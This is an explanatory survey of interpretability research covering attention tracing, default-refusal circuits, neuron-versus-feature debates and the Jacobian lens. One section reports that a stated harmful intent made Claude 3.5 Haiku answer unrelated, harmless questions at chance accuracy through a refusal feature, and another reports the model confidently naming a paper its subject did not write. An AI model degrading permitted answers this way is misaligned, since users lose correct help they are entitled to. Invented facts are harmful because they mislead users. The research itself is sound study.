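Ameisen and colleagues found that treating attention as a constant made their graphs essentially useless on many prompts. According to *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025), earlier methods for linking features also treated attention this way.

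### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A solution comes from Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*. A head's attention score for two positions is the dot product of a query from one and a key from the other. The head makes both by multiplying the residual stream at each position by a matrix. Combining the two matrices into one, W, gives:

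attention score = query-side stream · (W × key-side stream)

Each stream is approximately a sum of features, and adding a bias and an error term makes the sum exact. Multiplying out the two sums gives one term for every pair of features:

contribution of a pair = query feature's activation × key feature's activation × (query feature's direction · (W × key feature's direction))

These terms, together with those for the biases and errors, add up to the attention score. Here is an invented example for the second "Aunt", where the query comes from, and "Sally", where the key comes from:

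| At the second "Aunt" | At "Sally" | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|
| "Aunt's name" feature, activation 2 | "Aunt's name" feature, activation 1.5 | 2 × 1.5 × 1 = 3 |
| Bias | "First name" feature, activation 1 | 1 × 0.5 = 0.5 |

The score for "Sally" is 3.5. If the only other candidate is "sad", with a score of 0, softmax gives "Sally" 97% of the attention. Without the "aunt's name" feature at "Sally", its score would be 0.5 and it would get 62% of the attention.

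A head multiplies the two activations, so a pair contributes nothing unless both features are active. This lets the head match pairs such as "Paris" with "France", which a single sum and threshold can't do. The drawback is the number of pairs, which is 10,000 for every head and every two positions when each position has 100 active features.

Researchers also need to know which attention heads matter for a given edge, but this is hard to calculate in graphs made with transcoders because an edge can pass through several attention layers. At each layer, information can go through any one head or bypass them all, so with ten heads per layer and five layers to cross, it can take 11⁵ routes, or about 161,000. Kamath and colleagues therefore trained sparse autoencoders on the residual stream at every layer and linked only features in neighbouring layers. Each edge then passes through at most one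 attention layer, so they can calculate each head's share of it. But they lose the main advantage of transcoders, because links through the MLP layers are no longer linear and may hold only for the prompt under study.

The method explains a position's score, but the share of attention the position gets also depends on the scores of all other positions. "Sally" would get more attention if its own score rose or a competing word's score fell. The researchers calculate the scores for every position, but they still have to search them by hand for pairs that reduce attention to a competitor.

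### What the pairs revealed

In the "Aunt Sally" example, Kamath and colleagues found two steps. At the first "Sally", some attention heads respond to a first-name feature preceded by a feature for titles such as "Aunt" or "Mr." These heads copy information forward from the title, which gives "Sally" a feature that marks it as the name of an aunt. At the second "Aunt", other heads that attend to names, especially those of aunts and uncles, attend to "Sally" and activate features that make the model more likely to say it.

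To test the second step, the researchers turned down the "name of an aunt or uncle" features at "Sally", but only where certain heads used them to calculate attention. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead. To get this effect, they had to make the change in roughly 3% to 10% of all heads. When they froze the attention of the other heads, fewer than half as many were enough, which suggests that the other heads compensate when they are not frozen.

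In the World War II question, the important heads respond to "correct answer" features, which are active at the option 1945. The heads attend to correct answers to some extent in any context, and more strongly when the text calls for a multiple-choice answer. When the researchers turned these features down at the correct option and up at a wrong one, the model's choice changed. It is less clear how the model identifies 1945 as correct. Features for the end of the war contribute, but error nodes hide most of the inputs from other words.

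A third case shows that even a complete list of active features can leave out the step that determines the answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes" when asked whether a banana is yellow and "No" when asked whether it is red. Similar features at "banana" feed the later features that lead to the answer both times, but different attention heads carry the information. One set of heads attends to "banana" when the colour fits, and its output activates a feature for plausible properties. Another set attends to "banana" when the colour doesn't fit and activates a feature for statements that clash.

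Kamath and colleagues turned a "yellow" feature down and a "red" feature up in the queries of these heads. Attention moved from the first set to the second, and the answer changed from "Yes" to "No". The same heads also distinguished 18 + 5 = 23 from 18 + 6 = 23. Kamath and colleagues found no clear sign that the model first works out the right colour or sum and then compares it with the one in the question.

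### When a harmful purpose changes the answer

Attention can also explain how one sentence in a prompt makes a model answer an unrelated question incorrectly. In Anthropic's November 2025 *Circuits Updates*, Goel, Gurnee and colleagues describe a preliminary study of 129 two-option questions, all of which Claude 3.5 Haiku answered correctly. When a sentence before the question stated that the user intended harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. That is about the accuracy of random guessing, so the model did not switch to the wrong option every time.

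Of the three explanations the researchers considered, interference with attention was the one left after they checked the other two. The model still seemed to identify the right answer, since its "correct answer" feature was more active on the right option than on the wrong one in about 93% of cases. A late layer also didn't seem to be reversing the choice, because the heads that normally select the answer were already attending less reliably to the right option.

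The interference comes from a feature that responds to harmful content earlier in the text and a refusal feature at the position where the model selects its answer. Together they lower the attention score. In one of the heads, their interaction was 3.4 standard deviations below the average for 1,000 random feature pairs. The refusal feature had almost no interaction with the "correct answer" feature, so the harmful sentence doesn't seem to affect how the model identifies the correct option.

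Turning down the refusal feature restored accuracy to 93%, which is good evidence that the feature matters. The role of the harm feature is less certain, because turning it down on the correct option did not consistently restore the answer. The version of the model without assistant training answered every question correctly even with the harmful sentences. Goel and colleagues don't know whether that training created the mechanism or extended one that already existed.

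### Attention tracing on open models

In August 2025, the joint review by Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath reported that nobody had yet reproduced attention tracing on open models. *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* (Lin, Chanin and Hanna, 2026) has since announced a tool on Neuronpedia that does this for the open model Qwen3-1.7B. The tool builds graphs that include attention, using a method from OpenMOSS, a research team at Fudan University.

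The OpenMOSS method replaces the attention layers as well as the MLP layers. *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced Lorsa, the replacement for the attention layers. Lorsa uses thousands of small attention heads, few of them active at a time, and each writes along a single direction. This should help when a model spreads one function over several ordinary heads. In the Neuronpedia graphs, each Lorsa head is a node, and users can see which pairs of features contributed most to its attention. The announcement includes a version of the Dallas graph but no measurements of how faithful the new graphs are.

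Changing a model can make its attention easier to trace. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) gave GPT-2 extra training so that each head attended to fewer positions. Across ten graphs, explaining 90% of the attention behind an edge then took 3.4 times fewer heads and 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions. However, these results describe the retrained model, which may not work the same way as the original.

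An attention head that matches names in one text may do something else in another. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for examining what a head does across many texts.

### Declining by default

A chain of active features also leaves out features that are inactive because others suppress them. The best-studied example is the mechanism that determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers a question or says it doesn't know. Lindsey and colleagues traced it using prompts about an invented person, Michael Batkin. Outside the usual conversation format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball", a plausible guess. When a user asked which sport he plays, the model apologised and said it couldn't find a record of him.

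In the graph for the apology, features for sports promote the name of a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features promotes the apology more strongly. Features that respond to almost any conversation between a user and an assistant activate this group, so declining is the default even before the model has processed the details of the question. Features for unfamiliar names add to the effect and also seem to be active by default whenever a name appears.

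The model answers questions about Michael Jordan because his name activates features for known people and known answers, which inhibit the "can't answer" features. When Lindsey and colleagues activated the "known answer" features in the question about Batkin, the model named a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. When they suppressed those features in the question about Jordan, the model sometimes gave answers such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified".

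One result did not fit. If unfamiliar names help to make the model decline, then activating the "unknown name" features in the question about Jordan should produce an apology. It was not enough to do so. An invented example shows one possible reason. Suppose the "can't answer" feature has a threshold of 1.5 and receives these inputs:

| Question about | Default | Unknown name | Known answer | Sum | Activation |
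|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Batkin | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Jordan | 4 | 0 | −6 | −2 | 0 |
| Jordan, with "unknown name" activated | 4 | 2 | −6 | 0 | 0 |
| A half-recognised name | 4 | 0 | −3 | 1 | 0 |

In the third row, the "known answer" features still outweigh everything else, so the feature stays inactive. Alternatively, the graph may be missing part of the mechanism, as Lindsey and colleagues suspect their graphs generally are.

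*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) describes a similar mismatch, in which one direction in a model's internal activity perfectly separated invented names from real ones but made refusal words less likely. When the model was asked about the capital of "Norlandia", the activity at the same layer mostly promoted "Nor", the start of the invented name. So a signal that a name is unknown may be present without making the model decline to answer.

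### A familiar name without the facts

Claude 3.5 Haiku has made the type of error in the last row of the table. When Lindsey and colleagues asked it to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper in his field that he did not write. When they asked about Josh Batson, a member of their team, the model said that it could not confidently name a paper.

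Some of the "known answer" and "known person" features from the Jordan question were also active for Karpathy, though more weakly. They inhibited the "can't answer" features, and the model then produced a plausible title. Strongly suppressing these recognition features made the "can't answer" features more active, and the model eventually declined to answer. Activating the same recognition features in the question about Batson made the model invent an answer.

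The error therefore needs two explanations. Features for deep learning explain why the model chose that title, and an ordinary chain of active features could show this. To explain why the model gave a title at all, a researcher has to notice that the "can't answer" features, which are normally active, were inactive.

Other models may not decline by default. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on answerable questions and on questions that had no definite answer or lacked necessary information. Just before each response, they compared the highest logit among words that begin an answer with the highest among words that begin an admission of ignorance. On average, the answer word had the higher logit for 27% of the unanswerable questions.

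Typically, about 5% of the attention heads and MLP layers accounted for this preference. Those that favoured answering acted in earlier layers, while those that favoured abstaining acted later and were often too weak to reverse the earlier effect. Amplifying the first group tenfold almost eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but amplifying the second group even a thousandfold barely reduced the number of unsupported answers.

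In these models, the tendency to answer builds up first and the correction comes too late, whereas Claude 3.5 Haiku has to switch off a default refusal before it can answer. The studies are hard to compare because Nguyen and colleagues examined whole attention heads and layers rather than features, and a question without an answer differs from one about an obscure person. Still, the "can't answer" circuit has so far been found in only one model.

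### Finding features that might have been active

Suppressed features are hard to pick out from the other inactive features because only a few hundred of a transcoder's millions of features are active at any token. Most inactive features are irrelevant, since nothing in the text would activate them. *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations* (Swain and Dutta, 2026) proposes a score for finding the features that the text does push towards activation but that other features suppress.

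Lindsey and colleagues found the "can't answer" features by comparing two prompts that differed mainly in whether the model knew the person. A feature that is active for Batkin but not for Jordan may have been suppressed in the Jordan prompt. The comparison narrows the search from millions of inactive features to the few that the Batkin prompt activates. Researchers can then add such a feature to the Jordan graph, although it is inactive there, and look for negative edges leading to it.

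The second step is necessary because a feature can also become inactive by losing inputs that activated it. In the invented example, the "can't answer" sum falls by 8 between Batkin and Jordan. Losing the "unknown name" input alone would lower the sum by only 2, to 4, which is well above the threshold. Inhibition from other features lowers it by another 6, which makes the feature inactive.

Paired prompts work only if the researcher already suspects which difference matters, and they miss any feature that is inactive on both prompts. Ameisen and colleagues suggest switching off active features one at a time to see which inactive ones become active. This needs no second prompt, but it would miss a feature that two others suppress if either one alone can keep it inactive.

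Searching the transcoder's weights doesn't solve the problem either. If one feature always suppresses another, the two are never active together, so the correction for interference reduces the weight between them to zero. The correction therefore removes the strongest cases of suppression along with the meaningless connections.

### Other ways for a word to change the subject

In the simplest kind of chain, a word activates a feature and the feature promotes a topic. This describes links such as the one from "Dallas" to "Texas" well. But a word can also change which earlier words the model attends to, or suppress a feature that would otherwise have favoured a different answer. Either effect can change the topic even if the word activates no feature that promotes the new one.

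A language model might complete "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver" because "yellow" activates school-bus features, draws attention that would otherwise go to "works", or suppresses features for office jobs. Switching off the school-bus features would not show which of these happened, because all three might work through those features.

Two further experiments could test whether attention and suppressed features contribute. Researchers could run the yellow prompt with the attention weights from "He likes blue. He works as a", which has the same structure. If "school bus driver" then became much less likely, the change in attention would be part of the cause. They could also look for job features that are active on the blue prompt but not on the yellow one, then run the yellow prompt with those features set to their blue-prompt activity. If this brought back the blue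 prompt's answers, "yellow" would have changed the output at least partly by suppressing those features.

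## Neurons or learned features: which units should the chain be made of?

Most of the chains described so far consist of learned features, which researchers can find only after training a transcoder or a sparse autoencoder. A chain can also be made of the neurons in the model's MLP layers, which requires no extra training. It also avoids reconstruction errors, because neurons are part of the model, while learned features only approximate what it computes. By 2023, many researchers had concluded that neurons were too hard to interpret to be useful. Several studies from 2026 argue that this was a mistake, and others dispute their evidence.

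### Why researchers turned to learned features

The main complaint against neurons was that people couldn't tell what they did. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a co-author of *Zoom In* who now works at Goodfire, recalls two results from 2023. The median neuron in Bricken and colleagues' small model scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it. A project Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, even by its most generous measure.

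*Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reported more mixed results. It used simple classifiers to detect a property of the text from a limited number of neurons, sometimes only one. In early layers, many properties could be detected only from combinations of neurons, while middle layers had neurons that seemed dedicated to a single property.

Research on image recognition also provides evidence against using neurons as the units. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* compares single neurons with principal components, the directions along which a layer's activity varies most, as ways to explain AlexNet, an early image network. The principal components gave more complete and more understandable explanations.

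In Ameisen and colleagues' own comparison, transcoders also did better than thresholded neurons, which are the model's neurons with all weak activity set to zero.

Superposition is one possible reason that neurons are confusing, and *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists three others. In one, the concepts are at right angles to each other but not lined up with the neurons. Suppose a model uses two neurons for two concepts, with activity (1, 1) for music and (1, −1) for rivers. The first neuron responds to both, although the model stores no more concepts than it has neurons. Learned features would be clearer than neurons in this case too, but there would be no need for more features than neurons.

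### A fairer count of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that earlier comparisons of circuits used the wrong numbers to represent neurons. Earlier studies treated each number in an MLP layer's output as a neuron. But a single neuron adds a whole vector to that output and can change almost every number in it, so describing one neuron's effect this way may take thousands of numbers.

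The researchers, all at the research organisation Transluce, suggest that real neurons work better because the model applies its nonlinear function to each neuron separately. This would make training more likely to line up useful distinctions with individual neurons. The individual numbers in the output have no similar advantage.

They tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", after which the model should prefer "does" to "do". The measure was the logit of the correct verb form minus that of the wrong one. They chose the most important units using 300 pairs of sentences, then tested them on 40 new pairs in two ways:

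- They held all the other units at their average activity. If the chosen units are sufficient, the preference for the correct verb should survive.
- They held the chosen units at their average activity instead. If nothing important is missing from the list, the preference should disappear.

Circuits made of real neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits made of the numbers in the output. Features from sparse autoencoders still did slightly better, until the researchers switched to a new method, RelP, for estimating each unit's importance. RelP needs one backward pass through a simplified model in which attention weights, normalisation and part of the nonlinear function stay fixed. With RelP, about 200 of the model's roughly 459,000 neurons were enough for a near-perfect result on both tests.

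This removes one argument for learned features, although the evidence comes mainly from a simple grammatical task. Further results from two Gemma 2 models, with a second published set of autoencoders, support the same conclusion. Arora and colleagues did not compare neurons with cross-layer transcoders. They note that Ameisen and colleagues had not tried replacing the transcoder features with all the neurons, with no threshold.

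The connections between neurons were also far less sparse than the neurons themselves. The 1,000 most important neurons had up to 500,000 possible connections per sentence, and keeping just over 80% of the preference for the correct verb required about 100,000 of them. A short list of neurons can therefore have far too many connections for anyone to read as a chain.

### The Dallas chain in neurons

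Arora and colleagues also rebuilt the Dallas chain in the version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions. Their method found 257 important neurons for the question. They picked out 23 that had especially meaningful automatic descriptions, written for an earlier study, and sorted them into six groups: "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". These groups match the categories in the original trace, although the model and the units are different.

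They then multiplied the activity of each group by a number between −4 and 4. For every group except "state", this changed the model's top answer in ways that fitted the group's label. Suppressing the "Texas" neurons, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states, and four other groups had similarly fitting effects.

One neuron was described as responding to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Changing this neuron's activity alone changed the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas", in most of 50 questions of the same kind.

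The experiment shows that a chain of neurons can pass the same kind of test as a chain of features, but not that the chain is easy to find or complete. The groups cover only 9% of the neurons the method identified, and the researchers had also excluded 12 neurons by hand from all their circuits. Some neurons fit their group's label only loosely. One "Dallas" neuron responds mainly to Houston, and a "say Austin" neuron responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret.

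### Whether the old evidence was misread

Cammarata makes the broader claim that the classic examples of superposition, including his own, were mistakes. In *Zoom In*, he and his colleagues described a car detector whose output seemed to spread over several dog neurons. They thought the network was storing the car feature in those neurons so that later neurons could recover it. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron reads that combination, and he knows of no other published circuit with the same pattern.

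He also retrained InceptionV1, the image network from that study, with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had been interpretable before, but he judges 99% to 100% of them to be easily interpretable after retraining.

His versions of the improved network, which covered a 300-fold range of sizes, allow a more direct test of whether a shortage of neurons forces unrelated concepts together. Neurons in the smallest networks stood for broader categories; if a shortage had that effect, they should have been the most confusing. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, where a larger one had several for particular kinds of car. This is good evidence that mixed neurons are avoidable in image networks, but weaker evidence about language models, which have to represent many more concepts.

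Cammarata thinks that most neurons that still look mixed started by detecting one thing and came to detect related things step by step. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy" and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final neuron might take its triggers for an arbitrary mixture.

Cammarata's estimate for language models comes from a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B. In this model and many other recent ones, a neuron calculates two weighted sums, passes one through a nonlinear function and multiplies the two results. Its activity can therefore be positive or negative, and negative activity adds the negative of its output vector. Cammarata counts each sign separately and calls it a pole. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

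Cammarata warns that the 90% depends on how much weak activity one counts and on what one considers a single job. Counting related offshoots as one job makes the second problem worse. If "diy" and "do it yourself" are one job because one grew out of the other, a generous judge can connect almost any two triggers. A description that correctly predicts a neuron's behaviour in new cases is stronger evidence than a judgement that its triggers belong together.

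### Predicting a neuron from its description

Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), provides such tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. In this design, each MLP layer consists of many smaller networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them.

Setting the weakest 92.2% of the chosen experts' neurons to zero on each token raised the model's prediction error by only 2.9%. This matters for interpretation because neurons are usually easiest to describe when they are strongly active.

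They also defined a neuron's job differently. They traced which earlier units drive the neuron and which later units use its output, rather than checking whether the texts that activate it are alike. Cases with similar connections form one mode. Most neurons had a single mode, or one that mattered far more than the others. For example, one neuron's main mode was for Colorado, and it also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

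AI agents then experimented on neurons and wrote short descriptions of them. The researchers tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A language model used the description to judge whether a passage would activate the neuron. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
- **Simulation.** A model predicted the neuron's activity token by token, on text where the neuron was strongly active. Using the predicted activity in place of the real one repaired 73% of the repairable damage from switching the neuron off.
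- **Writing new text.** A model wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

The first test is fairly easy, because even a vague description such as "sport" can separate relevant passages from random ones. The other two are more convincing, because a description has to be quite precise to replace a neuron's activity token by token, and the new passages show that the descriptions apply beyond the texts the agents had seen. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic. Their results also concern one neuron at a time, whereas a chain depends on many neurons acting together.

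### Neurons with several triggers and one effect

A neuron can respond to unrelated texts and still have the same effect on the output each time. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) therefore studied what neurons add to the output. They used the Jacobian lens, which shows which words an internal vector makes a model more likely to write. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once.

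One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to John the Gospel writer. These subjects have nothing in common except the name "John", which the neuron promotes in both cases. The neuron's automatic description covers only when it activates and doesn't mention the name.

This kind of ambiguity does limited harm to a feature-activation chain, because the link from the neuron to the output is the same in both texts and the prompt shows which trigger was present. But the 1% figure covers only concepts that a neuron adds at the same time. A neuron that promotes one concept when its activity is positive and another when it is negative could pass on every prompt despite having two functions.

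Shone and Dunlap also found that when they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. This is evidence against the objection that a direction's meaning changes from layer to layer, which would make it hard to connect neurons in different layers. They confirm another objection, that facts are spread over many neurons, since it usually took changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. But those neurons mostly represented concepts related to the fact. A factual chain made of neurons may therefore be very wide but still readable at each point.

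*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) tested neurons on practical tasks. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering with neurons' output vectors worked about as well as steering with trained methods. So a single neuron's direction can control the output about as much as a learned one, although the neuron may not have that much influence in ordinary text.

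The website *Neuron Persona Library* shows how uneven this influence is. It tested each of the 442,368 neurons in Qwen3-8B by pushing it up and then down, asking the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, or 3.9%, the model said it was someone or something other than an AI. With one neuron pushed up, it said it was a smallpox virus. The pushes were very strong, between half and 1.25 times the typical length of the whole residual stream vector, so the replies show what pushing along a neuron's direction can do but not what the neuron normally does. A neuron that didn't change this answer might also clearly change the answer to another question.

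### How many neurons one token needs

The strongest published criticism of Goodfire's claims concerns the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same test to 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. It measured how many neurons a model must keep for each token to limit the rise in its prediction error to 2.9%.

Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the total number of neurons grew much faster, so the number needed per token rose in all four families of dense models (those without separate experts):

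| Model family | Parameters | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

They also found that Goodfire's figure of 7.8% leaves out one expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. This expert processes every token, and Goodfire did not remove any of its neurons. With it included, the share of active neurons kept is about 18% under Goodfire's rule, or 12% if all the neurons are ranked together.

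The mixture-of-experts design may also make neurons look more selective, because a router sorts the tokens before an expert's neurons respond to them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, the neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method sorted the tokens instead of the router. The researchers have not yet repeated this check on the model Goodfire used.

These large counts are compatible with the 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found, because preserving a choice between two verb forms is a much smaller task than preserving all of a model's predictions. But the counts show how hard it would be to describe a whole model in neurons. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku averaged only 235 active features per token, about a thousandth of the number of neurons needed for the largest Gemma 3 model.

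This comparison favours transcoders too much, since they meet a far lower standard of accuracy. Their list of features is short partly because the rest of the computation ends up in the error nodes. A short list of neurons also leaves out neurons that affect the model, but a researcher can look up each missing one, whereas an error node has no parts to examine.

These tests can also be criticized for the texts they use. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) argues that interpretability research matters most when a model behaves unexpectedly, so results on ordinary text are not enough. The post suggests testing the methods on nonsense, on attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and on random patterns that the model can learn only from the prompt. Transcoders have already had trouble with such text. When the prompt was the scrambled request for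 a password-searching program, error nodes hid almost everything. Neurons would leave no reconstruction error on that prompt, but their descriptions might still be wrong.

### Two descriptions of addition

Both sides of this dispute assume that a chain consists of separate units, but a shape may describe the calculation better in the case of addition. In the trace of 36 + 59, a lookup table feature responds when one number ends in 6 and the other ends in 9, and it activates a "sum ends in 5" feature. Other researchers have found evidence that language models place numbers along a helix, a curve like a coiled spring.

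In a simple version of this idea, the distance along the coil represents a number's size, and the angle around it represents the last digit. If one full turn takes ten numbers, each step of 1 adds 36 degrees:

angle of a number = 36° × the number, leaving out full turns

The angle of 36 is then 216°, and the angle of 59 is 324°. They add up to 540°, which is one full turn plus 180°. The number 95 also has an angle of 180°, so adding the angles gives the correct last digit. This works for every pair of numbers.

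The two accounts can describe the same internal activity. Suppose a feature reads in the direction of 216°, the angle for a last digit of 6. If every number is at distance 1 from the centre of the coil, the dot product is 1 for numbers ending in 6 and about 0.81 for numbers ending in 5 or 7. With a threshold of 0.9, the feature is therefore active only for numbers ending in 6. Ten such features can identify every last digit, but a researcher would have to compare their directions, not just read their labels, to see that the digits form a circle.

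The accounts seem to differ more about the calculation itself. A lookup table needs an entry for each of the 55 possible pairs of last digits, whereas the helix needs one rule. But a model doesn't store angles as single numbers that it can add. It stores positions, and combining two positions requires multiplication:

cos(a + b) = cos a × cos b − sin a × sin b

A layer that can only add inputs and apply thresholds has to approximate these products, for example with units that respond to particular pairs of digits. The model could therefore be building an approximate rotation from the lookup features, in which case the two accounts would not conflict.

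The existing interventions don't settle the question. When Lindsey and colleagues swapped one lookup feature for another, the last digit of the answer changed as expected. Both accounts allow for this, because the new feature's output could be either another table entry or another position on the circle. Switching off a transcoder feature can't help much either, because the feature is inactive on other pairs of digits and removing it can't affect them.

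Neurons might provide a better test. A researcher could switch off the neurons that matter most for 6 + 9 and give the model all the other pairs. If only 6 + 9 went wrong, the model would contain something very close to a table entry. Errors that rose and fell regularly around the circle would suggest a rotation. Errors scattered over many pairs would be ambiguous, because table entries in superposition would share neurons too.

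### Connections that do no work

Even with better units, a model's chains would still be hard to read, because many of the connections between units may be meaningless. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that models use superposition to compress information in the residual stream but not in their neurons. Her reasons are that compression is needed much more in the stream, and that superposition everywhere would create too much noise. If she is right, neurons could be good units and still have misleading connections, because they pass information to each other through the compressed stream.

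Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, identified such connections in a one-layer model with 2.9 million parameters. They replaced its MLP layer with a transcoder and calculated the direct connections between tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million connections, over 100 times the number of parameters in the model.

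One example is the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", the name of a chemical that carries signals between nerves. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so the connection can only make predictions worse. It exists because thousands of tokens and features share a stream of 256 numbers, and the model therefore can't adjust every connection separately.

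The researchers measured two properties of each connection:

- **Effectiveness** is how much the connection changes the model's output probabilities, on average over many texts.
- **Helpfulness** is how much the prediction error rises when they remove the connection. It is negative if the model improves.

The connection from "IN" to "utions" was about a thousand times less effective than the most effective ones from the same token, because other parts of the model almost always outweighed it. Ranking the connections by effectiveness moved "E" up to second place.

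The strongest connections were an unreliable guide for building a chain. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, they were useful and easy to understand. But for a feature that responds to the ends of French words, they led to Arabic characters, so a chain built from them would have been misleading.

Removing the least effective 70% of connections raised the prediction error by only 0.01, compared with a total of about 3.3. But in a random sample, 47.6% of connections improved the model's predictions on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 90% of the total benefit would take 2.4% of the connections, or about 8 million, which is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

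So even without the meaningless connections, this tiny model is too complicated to read in full. The researchers conclude that tokens and transcoder features are probably not the best units for describing it. They note that some of their transcoder's features were polysemantic, the same fault that led researchers away from neurons.

Interference may also matter more on unusual text. An earlier note in the Transformer Circuits Thread mentions the hypothesis that interference helps cause adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a network fail. On this view, a connection that other parts of the model normally outweigh could sometimes determine the output. Leaving that connection out of the description would make the description clearer but hide the cause of the failure.

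### Models trained to have readable circuits

Another option is to train a model whose units and connections are easier to interpret. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described transformers trained with most of their weights fixed at zero, so that each neuron has only a few connections. For a given task, the researchers removed everything the model didn't need and examined the small circuit that remained.

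At a given size, models with fewer nonzero weights were easier to interpret but less capable. Larger models offered a better combination of the two, but the researchers had difficulty keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, while current language models have billions of parameters. The researchers also report early results from adapting the method to explain existing models.

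Turner and colleagues note that such circuits can still be unfaithful to the model's computation. The removal step may keep whichever small circuit gives the right answers, even if the full model reaches them differently. These models are useful for testing interpretation methods on simpler connections, but finding a chain in one isn't evidence that an ordinary model uses the same chain.

### A test that could decide between the units

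None of these studies compares how well neurons and transcoder features predict the effects of new interventions on new prompts, which is the task that matters most for chains. Arora and colleagues come closest, because they tested their circuits on sentences they had not used to choose the neurons. But the new sentences followed the same templates, and the tests only set units to zero or held them at their average activity.

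A better comparison would use one model and require predictions in advance. For example, two teams could study the Dallas and Oakland prompts, one using neurons and the other transcoder features, with the same number of units and the same amount of time. Each team would then predict how much the logits of "Tallahassee" and several other words will change on a prompt about Miami when the activity of its units for Florida is halved.

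Halving a group of features is a different change from halving a group of neurons, and each team would have an advantage in predicting the effects of changes to its own units. Both teams should therefore also predict the effects of changes that aren't defined in terms of features or neurons, such as replacing the whole residual stream at "Miami" with its value from a prompt about Oakland.

The size of each effect should count as well as its direction. Suppose the logit of "Tallahassee" changes by −2, −1 and 0 in three experiments. One team predicts −1.8, −1.1 and −0.2, and the other predicts −6, −3 and −1. Both rank the effects correctly, but the squared errors total 0.09 for the first team and 21 for the second. Always predicting the average change of −1 would give a total of 2, so the second team's chain would be worse than no chain for estimating sizes.

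Randomised versions of both kinds of unit would show how much of the accuracy comes from the units themselves. The prompts should include the unusual kinds of text that testingthewaters lists. The same post suggests that an explanation should at least be more informative than the prompt alone. Anyone who knows the capitals of US states can guess "Tallahassee" without looking inside the model, so the useful test cases are prompts that lead people to predict the wrong output.

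## Readouts of unspoken concepts, and their use on deployed models

Researchers have to label neurons or learned features before they can read a chain of them, and many labels turn out to be wrong or too coarse. A lens avoids this step by translating the activity at one point in the model into a ranked list of words from the model's vocabulary. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* and used it to look for concepts that a model uses but doesn't write down. They ran most of their experiments on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

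### How the Jacobian lens produces a list of words

The lens estimates how the output would change if the residual stream at some layer changed slightly. It relies on a Jacobian, the kind of table that researchers also use to build attribution graphs. Here the table shows how the final vector at position t′ responds to the residual stream at layer L and position t. The researchers calculate many such tables and average them:

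J at layer L = average of (change in the final vector at t′ ÷ small change in the layer-L vector at t)

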